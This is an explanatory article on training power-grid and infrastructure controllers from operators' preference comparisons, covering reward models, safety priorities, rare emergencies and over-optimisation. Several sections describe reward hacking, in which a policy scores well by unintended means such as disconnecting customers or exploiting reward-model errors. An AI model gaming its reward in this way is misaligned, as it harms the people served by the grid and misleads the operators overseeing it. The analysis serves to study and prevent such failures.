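# Training control policies for critical infrastructure from operator preference feedback

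## Grid control and learning from operators' preferences

Training control policies from operator preference feedback uses the judgements of people who run power grids and similar infrastructure to build automatic controllers for those systems. An operator, who runs a grid or plant from a control room, compares two short stretches of recorded or simulated operation and picks the better one. A learning algorithm builds a scoring function from many such choices. A second algorithm then searches for a high-scoring policy, which is a rule that maps the state of the system to a control action. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots. It is appealing for power grids because operators weigh things that are hard to put into an equation.

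### Relieving an overloaded line

Every transmission line has a thermal limit, above which the conductor overheats and sags towards the ground. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints on operators' work: keeping lines within their thermal limits, holding voltage in a safe range, and balancing generation with load.

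When a forecast shows an overload, the system operator (the organisation responsible for the transmission grid) has two main remedies. Redispatch changes planned generation, so that plants on one side of the bottleneck produce less and those on the other side produce more. A topology action switches lines or substation connections so that power takes another route. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation into two electrical nodes, which changes the flows in the surrounding grid. Switching costs almost nothing, while redispatch is expensive. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) puts Germany's congestion management cost at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

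An optimiser that considers only cost will switch a great deal. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, ran one on a 120-node test grid modelled on the German transmission grid as expected in 2037. Over a twelve-hour window in late December, its plan cut the objective (chiefly redispatch cost, with an extra penalty for curtailing renewables) by 47.3% compared with leaving the topology unchanged. The plan needed 76 switching actions because it switched between two nearly equivalent configurations almost every hour in the second half of the window. The researchers did not expect operators to accept it. Standing in for an operator, they edited the plan by hand, holding one configuration through the later hours and simplifying one substation in the earlier ones. These edits reduced the plan to ten switching actions and made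 the objective 0.2% worse.

Operators have reasons for accepting that trade-off. Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*), and each open coupler makes the grid more complicated to run. Heavy switching also moves the grid away from a fully meshed state that operators understand well. Somebody has to check each unfamiliar configuration for short-circuit currents, voltage angles and its effect on the plan for restoring supply after a blackout. The savings also shrink as switching increases. In an example on a standard 118-node test grid, *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that switching off five lines cut generation cost by 13.00%, while switching off 42 cut it by 18.68%.

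Operators are still willing to switch the network in some situations. *Optimal Transmission Topology for Facilitating the Growth of Renewable Power Generation* (2021) describes an operator on a training simulator whose first response to an overload was to switch the network. German planners already use topology actions in their day-ahead plans, which achieve about 70% of the improvement an optimiser finds, according to *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*. A controller would have to learn when a given switching action is worthwhile.

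Penalising each switching action would partly solve the problem without any preference learning. Groeneveld and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the Dutch system operator TenneT, reduced operators' criteria to four numbers: the worst line loading after a single failure, the number of extra busbars, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the standard configuration. For one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid, they computed every plan that no other plan beats on all four counts, and found 83 distinct trade-offs. Choosing among these still takes judgement, but learning how an operator weighs four known quantities is a far smaller task than learning from scratch what makes a plan good.

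The remaining, harder constraints have not yet been quantified. Gardner and colleagues list fourteen constraints on topology actions, ten of which cannot go directly into the optimisation software. These ten include staff availability, the effort of validating a new configuration, and compatibility with switching already planned for later.

### Who controls what, and how fast

The fastest controllers on a power grid act without a human operator. When a line short-circuits, protection relays (devices that monitor current and voltage at the equipment) open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second. They must act quickly because a fault that lasts too long can make the grid unstable. The European Union's regulation on system operation defines the "critical fault clearing time" as the longest a fault can last without the grid losing stability.

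The loss of a large generator sets off a slower sequence. Supply falls below demand, and the frequency drops across the interconnected grid. Governors on the remaining generators detect the drop locally and automatically raise output within seconds. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012), from the body that sets reliability standards for North America, classes this response as primary control. Primary control stops the fall but does not return the frequency to its target.

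Restoring the frequency is the work of secondary control, mostly through automatic generation control, in which a central computer sends new set-points to generators. The computer acts on a quantity called area control error, which in the European definition is

$$\text{ACE} = \Delta P + K\,\Delta f,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the gap in megawatts between actual and scheduled power exchange with neighbouring areas, $\Delta f$ is the frequency deviation, and $K$ converts hertz into megawatts. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* treats collecting the data for this sum less often than every six seconds as a violation. The corrections themselves take effect over minutes, and the dispatcher can add manual ones.

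Dispatch, the layer above these, sets how much each generator, battery or flexible load produces or consumes in each interval. Many North American markets do this every five minutes. European markets trade in larger zones and don't account for bottlenecks inside a zone. Germany and Luxembourg form a single zone, so their system operators have to relieve a good deal of congestion after the market has closed.

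Operators make most of their deliberate choices while clearing up such problems. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who work at the French system operator RTE, report in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators, who in North America need a certificate for the job, mostly explore remedies by hand and test them in a simulation tool before acting. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take hours, so operators must make some choices before a problem occurs. Westerbeck and colleagues report that the manual search for a topology in day-ahead planning takes about 45 minutes in Germany and that Belgian operators aim for under 30.

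Operators' preferences matter mainly for switching and redispatch, because relays must act too quickly to take them into account and automatic generation control already has a target that everyone accepts.

One rule limits every choice at this level. The N-1 rule requires that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Take two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW and each carrying 60 MW. Nothing is overloaded. If one line fails, though, its 60 MW shifts to the other, which then carries 120 MW, so the grid breaks the rule while every meter reads normal. Written out, the test looks at each line $e$ under every failure $o$ in a set $\mathcal{O}$ and takes the worst flow:

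$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \left| f_e^{(o)} \right| \le \bar f_e ,$$

where $f_e^{(o)}$ is the flow on the line after the failure and $\bar f_e$ is the line's limit. European law adds some gradation. A grid is in its normal state if it would stay within limits after any listed failure, counting the remedies operators could still apply. It enters the alert state when some listed failure would defeat those remedies, and the emergency state once it has actually broken a limit.

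The test's reliability depends on the list of failures it checks and the physical model it uses. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) mentions a case where a failure that another method had left off its list became critical after switching. Groeneveld and colleagues, who used a simplified power-flow model, caution that passing their version of the test does not show that voltages or dynamic stability are acceptable.

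### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which software finds a policy by trial and error. At each step $t$ the policy receives the state $s_t$, which for a grid might hold line loadings, voltages, generator outputs and switch positions. It returns an action $a_t$, such as opening a coupler. The simulator computes what happens next and issues a number called the reward, $r(s_t, a_t)$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time,

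$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is usually a neural network. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely, and it repeats this over a very large number of simulated episodes. Much of the grid research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps, so that one simulated day contains 288 decisions.

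Because the sum includes future rewards, a later, larger problem can outweigh an immediate saving. A policy can learn to start redispatch before an evening peak if the reward at the peak is low enough and $\gamma$ is close to 1, whereas optimisers that treat each hour separately don't account for the coming peak.

A policy's behaviour depends on its reward, which someone has to write. A reward that counts only redispatch cost leads to plans like the one with 76 switching actions, while one that counts only line loadings gives a high score to disconnecting customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the policy gets a high score by means its designers did not intend. Designers usually respond by adding penalty terms and adjusting their sizes until the behaviour looks right, which already relies informally on someone's preferences.

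### The preference pipeline

Preference learning makes that consultation explicit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern method, which uses neural networks for both the policy and the scoring function. Applied to a grid, the method works as follows.

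1. The current policy operates a simulated grid, and software cuts segments (short stretches of operation) out of the record and pairs them up.
2. A person looks at each pair and says which segment is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The method discards pairs of the last sort.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model, a function that scores states and actions so as to reproduce the person's choices.
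4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, with the reward model's scores in place of a hand-written reward.
5. The improved policy produces new segments, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment $A$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

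$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}} .$$

Suppose that segment A shows an hour in which the controller switches once and pays for some redispatch, while segment B shows a cheaper hour with seven switching actions. If the reward model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2, the formula predicts that an operator will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A lead of 2 points would raise this to 88%, and equal totals would give 50%. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the operator's choice, which here is 0.31 if the operator picks A and 1.31 if the operator picks B. Fitting the model means changing its weights to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons.

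The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 points to both segments does not change it. Comparisons alone therefore do not fix a score below which operation is unacceptable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the difference.

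Their results were good enough to start a field. With 700 comparisons from people, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without receiving the true reward. On seven Atari games, it used 5,500 comparisons and its results were less consistent. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward would be awkward to write by hand, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

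The conditions were much easier than a control room's. The clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors with no special training answered in three to five seconds each, and mistakes harmed nobody. A switching plan plays out over hours, and if an operator needed two minutes per pair, 700 comparisons would take about 23 hours and 5,500 would take more than 180. Shorter segments might be quicker to judge, but on a grid a segment might end before the overload caused by a switch appears. The method also failed to clear the first level of the game Q\*bert with human labels, possibly because short clips were confusing.

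A second difficulty is that the reward model scores only recorded states and actions. If an operator rejects a plan because the maintenance crew is away that afternoon, and the state contains no crew schedule, fitting will attribute the rejection to something the state does contain, perhaps the substation involved. Several of the unformalised constraints in the German work also depend on information missing from the state.

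Because expert time is scarce, some researchers have a language model make the comparisons. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) applies the same pipeline, including the Bradley–Terry formula, to road traffic, with labels from a language model. For grid dispatch, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (2026) has experts review and calibrate the language model's feedback, on the grounds that corrupted preference signals can steer the policy away from its intended behaviour. Such results test the pipeline but provide little evidence about operators' own judgement.

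### Five signals called feedback

Papers on grid control use the word "feedback" for at least five different things, and each carries different information.

- A comparison ranks one segment above another. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A comparison leaves open whether the better segment was any good.
- A rating gives a score or a verdict on a single segment, and so it can mark something as unacceptable. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed European operators proposed topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into a list of constraints for optimisation software, and the "why" was probably worth more to them than the verdict.
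- A correction changes a proposed action. In the interface built by Gardner and colleagues, a user can confirm a topology action, edit it, add one or forbid one, and the optimiser then runs again within those bounds. The edits train no reward model, so the same unwanted switching could turn up in the next day's plan.
- A demonstration is the operator's own handling of a situation. System operators have years of switching records, which makes demonstrations cheap. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, that a learner struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.
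- A logged override records that an operator rejected or replaced an action proposed by software. Nobody meant it as teaching. The log may show that an operator refused a switch at 14:10 without showing why, and an accepted proposal may mean agreement or merely that the operator was busy.

These signals can be combined or converted. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations, then improves it with a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. The same order would suit a grid, where an untrained policy produces segments too absurd to be worth an operator's time. An override that names a replacement can be converted into a comparison that ranks the replacement above the proposed action. But only the replacement was carried out on the grid, so someone has to simulate what the rejected action would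 have done.

### Simulator or live grid, advice or direct control

"Offline" has two meanings in this literature, one of which concerns the labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls learning from human feedback offline when it uses a fixed set of comparisons and online when people keep supplying new ones during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the policy reached situations that the reward model's training labels did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies.

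The other meaning concerns where the policy acts while it learns. A policy can train entirely in a simulator, with its weights frozen before it controls real equipment, or it can keep learning during live operation. Trial and error requires trying actions whose results are uncertain, and on a live grid an error could overload a line that serves a city. The two meanings don't have to go together. Operators can supply fresh comparisons throughout training while the policy acts only on a simulated grid, which avoids that risk during training. The policy's quality then depends on how accurate the simulator is and on whether operators judge a simulated hour as they would a real one.

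An assistant can learn from operators during live operation without experimenting on the grid. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe an assistant that collects operators' feedback on its help and also learns from their actions. The paper describes a design for this assistant rather than a trial of it. But such a system changes after its engineers have tested it, so a test passed in March is weaker evidence of the quality of its advice in June.

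In an advisory system, the software proposes actions and an operator decides whether to take them. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes one such system, which recommends topology actions to TenneT's operators for the same day or the next. Under direct control, actions go to the equipment without anyone approving them first. A flawed policy is therefore more dangerous under direct control than in an advisory system, provided that the advisory system's operator has time to review its proposals. Westerbeck and colleagues limited their own optimiser to 15 minutes so that operators could use the rest of the planning window to review its proposals and run further studies. A controller that acts every few seconds leaves no time for this, so a safety filter, a separate automatic check, would have to review each action and block or correct it if necessary before it reaches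 the equipment.

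## Theory: what comparisons can say about safety

Operators put the security of the grid before its cost. A controller trained on their comparisons will do the same only if its reward model can represent that priority, captures how much worse a blackout is than an expensive day, and covers the situations in which blackouts begin. Theorists have proved a good deal about each requirement, though not for power grids in particular. The proofs show that a failure is possible, or that a method works under stated assumptions, but not how often the failure would occur on a live grid.

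### Security before cost

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, ask which preferences reinforcement learning's expected sum of rewards can express. In their setting a preference ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over complete histories of operation. Write $A \preceq B$ if lottery $B$ is at least as good as lottery $A$, and $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C$ for the lottery that yields $A$ with probability $\alpha$ and $C$ otherwise. By a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, a reward expresses the ranking exactly when all of these conditions hold:

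- The ranking is a total preorder, so it covers every pair of lotteries and is transitive.
- It is convex. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never changes a comparison: for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \preceq B$ if and only if $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \preceq \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C$.
- It allows interpolation. If $A \preceq B \preceq C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

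An operator who gives security strict priority over cost violates interpolation. Consider a gamble that ends in a blackout with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise in a cheap day without one. Interpolation requires some $\alpha$ at which this gamble is exactly as good as an expensive day without a blackout. At $\alpha = 0$ the cheap day is certain, so the operator prefers the gamble. At any $\alpha$ above zero, the operator prefers the expensive day. Because the preference flips without passing through indifference, no reward can express it, even one that depends on the whole history.

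A second example violates convexity. Suppose an operator cares only about the probability of a flood whenever that probability is above zero. Between two flood-free years, she prefers the one with more power. Mixing the same 1% chance of a flood into both makes her indifferent between them, which convexity does not allow.

A best policy can still exist in such cases. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the ranking is a total preorder and meets a weaker condition called consistency, which requires that if $A \preceq B$, mixing $C into both sides must not reverse the order, although it may produce a tie. Both examples satisfy this. A total preorder alone is not enough. They construct one in which the best plan from the start avoids a certain action in a certain situation, but the best choice once that situation arises is to take it, so no policy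 can be optimal at both moments.

In *Learning Decisions from Preferences*, Precup connects these examples to a hydroelectric complex that she and two colleagues studied with the utility Hydro-Québec. The complex has three reservoirs with one turbine each, and the controller sets the turbines once a week without knowing how much water will arrive. It aims to produce as much power as possible over the year, subject to constraints in order of priority. Enough water must flow at the first turbine for fish to pass. During weeks 43–45, when the fish spawn, that flow must stay stable to within 35 cubic metres per second. The second reservoir should hold at least 1.36 billion cubic metres. Precup treats flooding of neighbouring land as an unacceptable risk, and the level of the second reservoir as a tie-breaker among plans that do equally well on flooding.

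The team spent a long time trying to write a reward for this, and reward hacking was a major problem. Constrained and risk-sensitive methods had parameters that were no easier to tune. The team settled on a random search over simple policies, which they scored in Hydro-Québec's simulator by annual production plus penalties for violations. Compared with the industry's existing solution, their best policy produced 0.5% more power and cut violations of the spawning constraint from 22% to 3.7%, while violations of the reservoir minimum rose from zero to 1.8%. Under a strict order of priority this is an improvement, because spawning ranks above the reservoir level. A version without inflow forecasts violated the spawning constraint more often than the existing solution (28% against 22%) but by much less on average (2.6 against 11). Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the frequency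 or the size of violations before an order of priority could rank those two. The team collected no preference labels, so the case shows that the reward was hard to write, but not whether comparisons would have been easier.

How much the impossibility result matters for a grid depends on whether operators' priority for security is strict. Working practice suggests it isn't, since the N-1 rule generally accepts the risk that two unrelated components fail together. If operators would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a blackout to save €10 million, they are willing to trade some security for money, and a single reward with a very large blackout penalty may express their preference.

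For preferences that are strict, the standard approach is to give the reward more than one component. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from an axiom called Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without it. Together with the usual axioms for safe outcomes, this implies a lexicographic reward with two components. The first tracks the probability of staying safe. The second tracks ordinary utility and matters only between policies that tie on the first. With discounting, and finitely many states and actions, one deterministic policy is then optimal from every starting state. Under the more common constrained approach, which minimises cost while holding expected harm below a limit, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the grid's starting state.

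Three invented plans for one day show how the approaches differ.

| Plan | Chance of blackout | Redispatch cost | Cost with a €100 million blackout penalty | Cost with a €1 billion blackout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 in 10 million | €500,000 | €500,010 | €500,100 |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | €300,000 | €300,100 | €301,000 |
| Cheap | 1 in 10,000 | €250,000 | €260,000 | €350,000 |

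The smaller penalty selects the cheap plan, and the larger one selects the middle plan, as does a limit of 1 in 100,000. Lexicographic priority selects the cautious plan, which a penalty would select only if it exceeded about €222 billion. But the lexicographic choice depends on a difference in risk of nine in ten million, far too small for a simulator to estimate reliably. Since no plan on a real grid has exactly zero risk, two plans would almost never tie on risk, so cost would almost never affect the choice. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack on the higher-priority goal, and someone has to choose how much. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

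Comparisons of recorded segments cannot show whether an operator gives avoiding blackouts strict priority or assigns them a finite penalty. The operator sees whether a blackout happened but not how likely it was. Strict priority and a finite penalty of any size would both lead the operator to choose the segment without the blackout, so more labels of this sort do not help. The existence theorems also concern distributions, and Precup describes the extension to samples as work in progress. Known limits such as line ratings and the N-1 rule are therefore better written as hard constraints, which a safety filter can enforce regardless of the reward model. This does not cover the constraints nobody has managed to write down, including the ten from the German study that could not go into the optimiser.

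### How much worse is a blackout?

For those, a reward model has to get the sizes of the reward differences right as well as their order. The Bradley–Terry model infers size from how often people agree on which option is better, and a constructed example shows the consequence.

Suppose operators compare an ordinary day with a day that has a blackout, and 99% of the labels reject the blackout. They also compare an ordinary day with one that is slightly cheaper, and 55% of the labels favour the saving. The reward model fits both shares exactly when the gaps in score are

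$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 \approx 4.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2 .$$

If an action achieves the saving but adds a probability $p$ of a blackout, its expected score relative to an ordinary day is $0.2 - 4.6\,p$. With unrounded scores, this is positive when $p$ is below about 4.4%. A policy that maximises expected score would therefore accept an added 4% risk of a blackout that day to get the saving. If the saving were worth €100,000 and the blackout cost €1 billion, a planner minimising expected cost would take the action only if $p$ were below 0.01%, a threshold more than 400 times lower.

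The calculation assumes that the policy keeps the saving even when the blackout happens. If a blackout wipes out the saving, the threshold falls to 4.2%. It also assumes that the simulator estimates $p$ correctly, that no hard constraint intervenes, and that nothing else in the training data affects the two gaps. Greater agreement lowers the threshold only slightly, because the gap grows with the logarithm of the odds. If one label in a million favoured the blackout, the policy would still take the saving at any risk below about 1.5%. A threshold of one in a million would need a gap of around 200,000 points, which no realistic number of labels could establish.

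Noisier labels make the policy tolerate a higher risk of blackout. If a tenth of all answers are random, the share rejecting the blackout drops from 99% to 94.1%, while the share favouring the saving barely moves, from 55% to 54.5%. The gaps shrink to 2.8 and 0.18, and the tolerated risk rises from 4.4% to 6.5%. With a fifth of answers random, it reaches 7.6%. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers restores the 4.4% if that rate is right. If operators answer randomly less often, the allowance makes the policy too cautious. It caps predicted agreement at 95%, so fitting it to a 99% share pushes the gap up without limit and the tolerated risk towards zero. The size of the blackout penalty therefore depends heavily on a guess about how often operators answer carelessly.

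*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a general version of this for language models. No algorithm given only which of two answers is better can always select the best available model, because the data do not show how much an improvement on one question matters relative to an improvement on another. Fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice can both win nearly every comparison, though the second matters far more. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so they do not even show how often people would agree. The result also applies to control, with one qualification. Comparisons between language-model answers concern a single question, whereas an operator can compare segments from different situations, or a week of expensive days with a week of cheap days and one overload. Comparing such combinations does give information about how much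 each outcome matters, provided that the segments are long enough to contain them.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much money they would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. Grid operators could similarly state how many euros they would spend on redispatch to avoid a segment. This is more natural than putting a price on chatbot answers because operators know what redispatch costs, but the amounts they state for an event that few of them have experienced are likely to be rough.

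A less demanding addition is to ask operators whether each segment was safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats each answer as a comparison with an imaginary segment that lies exactly on the safety limit. This sets the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack, but it doesn't determine how large the harms are. In many systems one violation triggers others, so most runs do little harm and a few do a great deal. The Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a more symmetrical distribution and underestimates the average harm. The finding is relevant to power grids, where line failures can cascade in the same way, although the tests used simulated robots and cars.

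On two navigation tasks with cost limits of 20 and 40, policies trained with the standard model reached true costs of 27 and 51. Li and colleagues changed the fitting so that an unsafe run must score beyond the limit by a clear margin, and added a term that spreads the learned costs further apart. The true costs fell to 18.5 and 37.5. Too large a margin made policies overcautious. The method also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, which real operators could not guarantee.

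### Emergencies missing from the data

A reward model also needs labels from the right situations. Take 2,000 comparisons, about 67 hours of work at two minutes each. If no segment appears twice, operators see 4,000 segments. A condition that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 segments is absent from all of them with probability

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{4000} \approx e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67 .$$

With hour-long segments, such a condition arises about once every 14 months, which is not unusual for a transmission grid. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 15,000 comparisons, or 500 hours. The formula assumes that segments are drawn independently, but segments from the same stormy night are related, and this clustering makes it more likely that the comparisons miss the condition entirely.

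To judge which response to the emergency is better, an operator needs a pair in which both segments contain the emergency and the controller handles it differently in each. If segments are paired at random, the chance that at least one of the 2,000 pairs is of this kind is about 1 in 50,000.

One way to handle gaps in the data is pessimism. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the algorithm subtracts from each estimated value a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, so the policy stays where the data are plentiful. A practical variant in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on different parts of the data and uses the lowest of their scores. With pessimism, the data roughly need to cover the best policy well instead of every policy the algorithm might consider.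 But *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that setting the penalty requires a bound on how badly the reward model might fit the truth, and a safe worst-case bound can be too crude to be useful.

Pessimism works best when a familiar alternative is available. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which the most pessimistic score consistent with the data is zero for every option, so the method has no basis for choosing. The same could happen in an unfamiliar grid emergency. A grid controller can't decline to act the way a chatbot can decline to answer, because leaving the switches alone is itself an action, and perhaps a bad one during a cascading failure.

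The more direct solution is to add emergencies to the data deliberately. Engineers can start simulated episodes from a list of severe faults and have operators compare different responses to the same fault. They can also use active querying, in which an algorithm picks the pairs whose labels should be most informative. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), one scheme for choosing pairs gave better rankings than random pairing when labels were almost unlimited, but labels from control-room operators are scarce. Neither approach can provide emergencies that the simulator cannot produce.

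Choosing the segments also introduces a bias. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a result showing that Bradley–Terry fitting, with unlimited labels and a free score for each option, ranks options by their Borda score. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, so it depends on the pool of alternatives. Suppose plan X beats 60% of ordinary segments and 90% of emergency segments, while plan Y beats 55% and 98%. X ranks higher in a pool of ordinary segments, but Y ranks higher once emergencies make up more than about 38% of the pool, even though no operator has changed any judgement. If the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly, the order would be the same in every pool, so the size of the bias depends on how badly the assumption fails.

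Weighting the labels back to their natural frequency removes this distortion, but the emergency labels can then have almost no effect on the reward model. If emergencies are 30% of the sample and 0.01% of real operation, each emergency label gets a weight of 1/3,000.

Generated emergencies also tend to resemble one another. Five hundred versions of the same line failure with slightly different loads are near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-duplicates can shift the scores of unrelated options. A known correction gives less weight to segments that resemble many others, but it requires a measure of how similar two segments are. Defining that measure for a grid takes expert judgment, because two states with almost identical flows may lie on opposite sides of a stability limit.

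Labels collected during training help with situations that the policy itself brings about. When Li and colleagues trained their cost model only on data gathered in advance, the policy reached 22.7 on the first navigation task, above the limit of 20. Adding small batches of labels on the policy's own behaviour helped bring this figure down to 18.5.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Over-optimisation is the loss that results when a policy scores highly because of errors in the reward model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds on an earlier definition, under which a learned reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies opposite to the true reward. If the set of policies includes a continuous range of probabilities for each action, as it usually does for neural networks, every learned reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or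 ranks them all equal. If the set is finite, some imperfect rewards are not hackable.

The paper proves a similar result for imperfect simulators, where that escape is not guaranteed. A grid policy trained on operators' preferences faces both problems, because the reward model approximates the operators and the simulator approximates the grid. The paper offers a partial remedy, a safe planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size. However, a single reversed pair is not necessarily dangerous, and the theorem does not give the size of the loss.

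In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the learned score as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus an error, and study what happens to $G$ as optimisation pushes $M$ above higher thresholds $m$. If the goal and error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, $G$ keeps improving. With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the error and no correlation, each extra point of score raises $G$ by about 0.8 points.

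The result reverses when extreme errors are common and the largest ones occur where the true value is low. In the paper's example

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the errors and $b$ how quickly large ones become rare. With $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the true value to a quarter. Nobody has measured which case describes a reward model for grid control. The harmful one is at least plausible, because errors are likely to be largest in the unfamiliar states where cascades begin.

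Keeping the policy close to a trusted one limits the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as any outcome in which the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. On a grid, the reference could be the operators' past practice. The method penalises differences in how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Suppose operators let the grid enter a certain stressed condition 0.01% of the time and the new policy does so 1% of the time. The measure of difference squares the change and divides the result by the reference frequency, so this change counts 1,000 times as much as an equal change in a condition that operators meet 10% of the time.

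*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that optimising the learned reward with the right penalty provably guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. In the paper's benchmark tests, the method scored better on the hidden true reward in every environment. The penalty's strength is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. Computing $r$ exactly requires knowing the true reward, and because past practice consists mostly of ordinary days, $r$ may be high even if the reward model is wrong about every emergency.

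Keeping the policy closer to its starting point also limits how much it can improve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on improvement for a given number of comparisons and a given limit on how far the policy may move from the starting policy. The bound holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward. For grid control, a modest gain over competent operators may be acceptable if the method reliably avoids doing worse than they do.

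### Operators who disagree

A system operator employs many people, and the usual pipeline pools their labels and treats disagreements between them as random error. Even with perfect data, pooling can rank first an option that the majority would not choose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If an option gets a point each time a person ranks it above another option, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red ranks first although three of the five people would choose blue.

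When the options are remedies for an overload, the pooled reward ranks one that every shift finds tolerable above one that most shifts prefer. This may be an advantage for security, since a remedy that some operators strongly distrust scores lower.

Some simple reward models require the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Their fitted scores can rank option A above option B even though every person prefers B. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so many labels about cost can determine the weights and produce scores that contradict a unanimous judgement about a rare hazard. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem extends to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reweighting the Bradley–Terry penalty can restore agreement with both unanimous and majority judgements.

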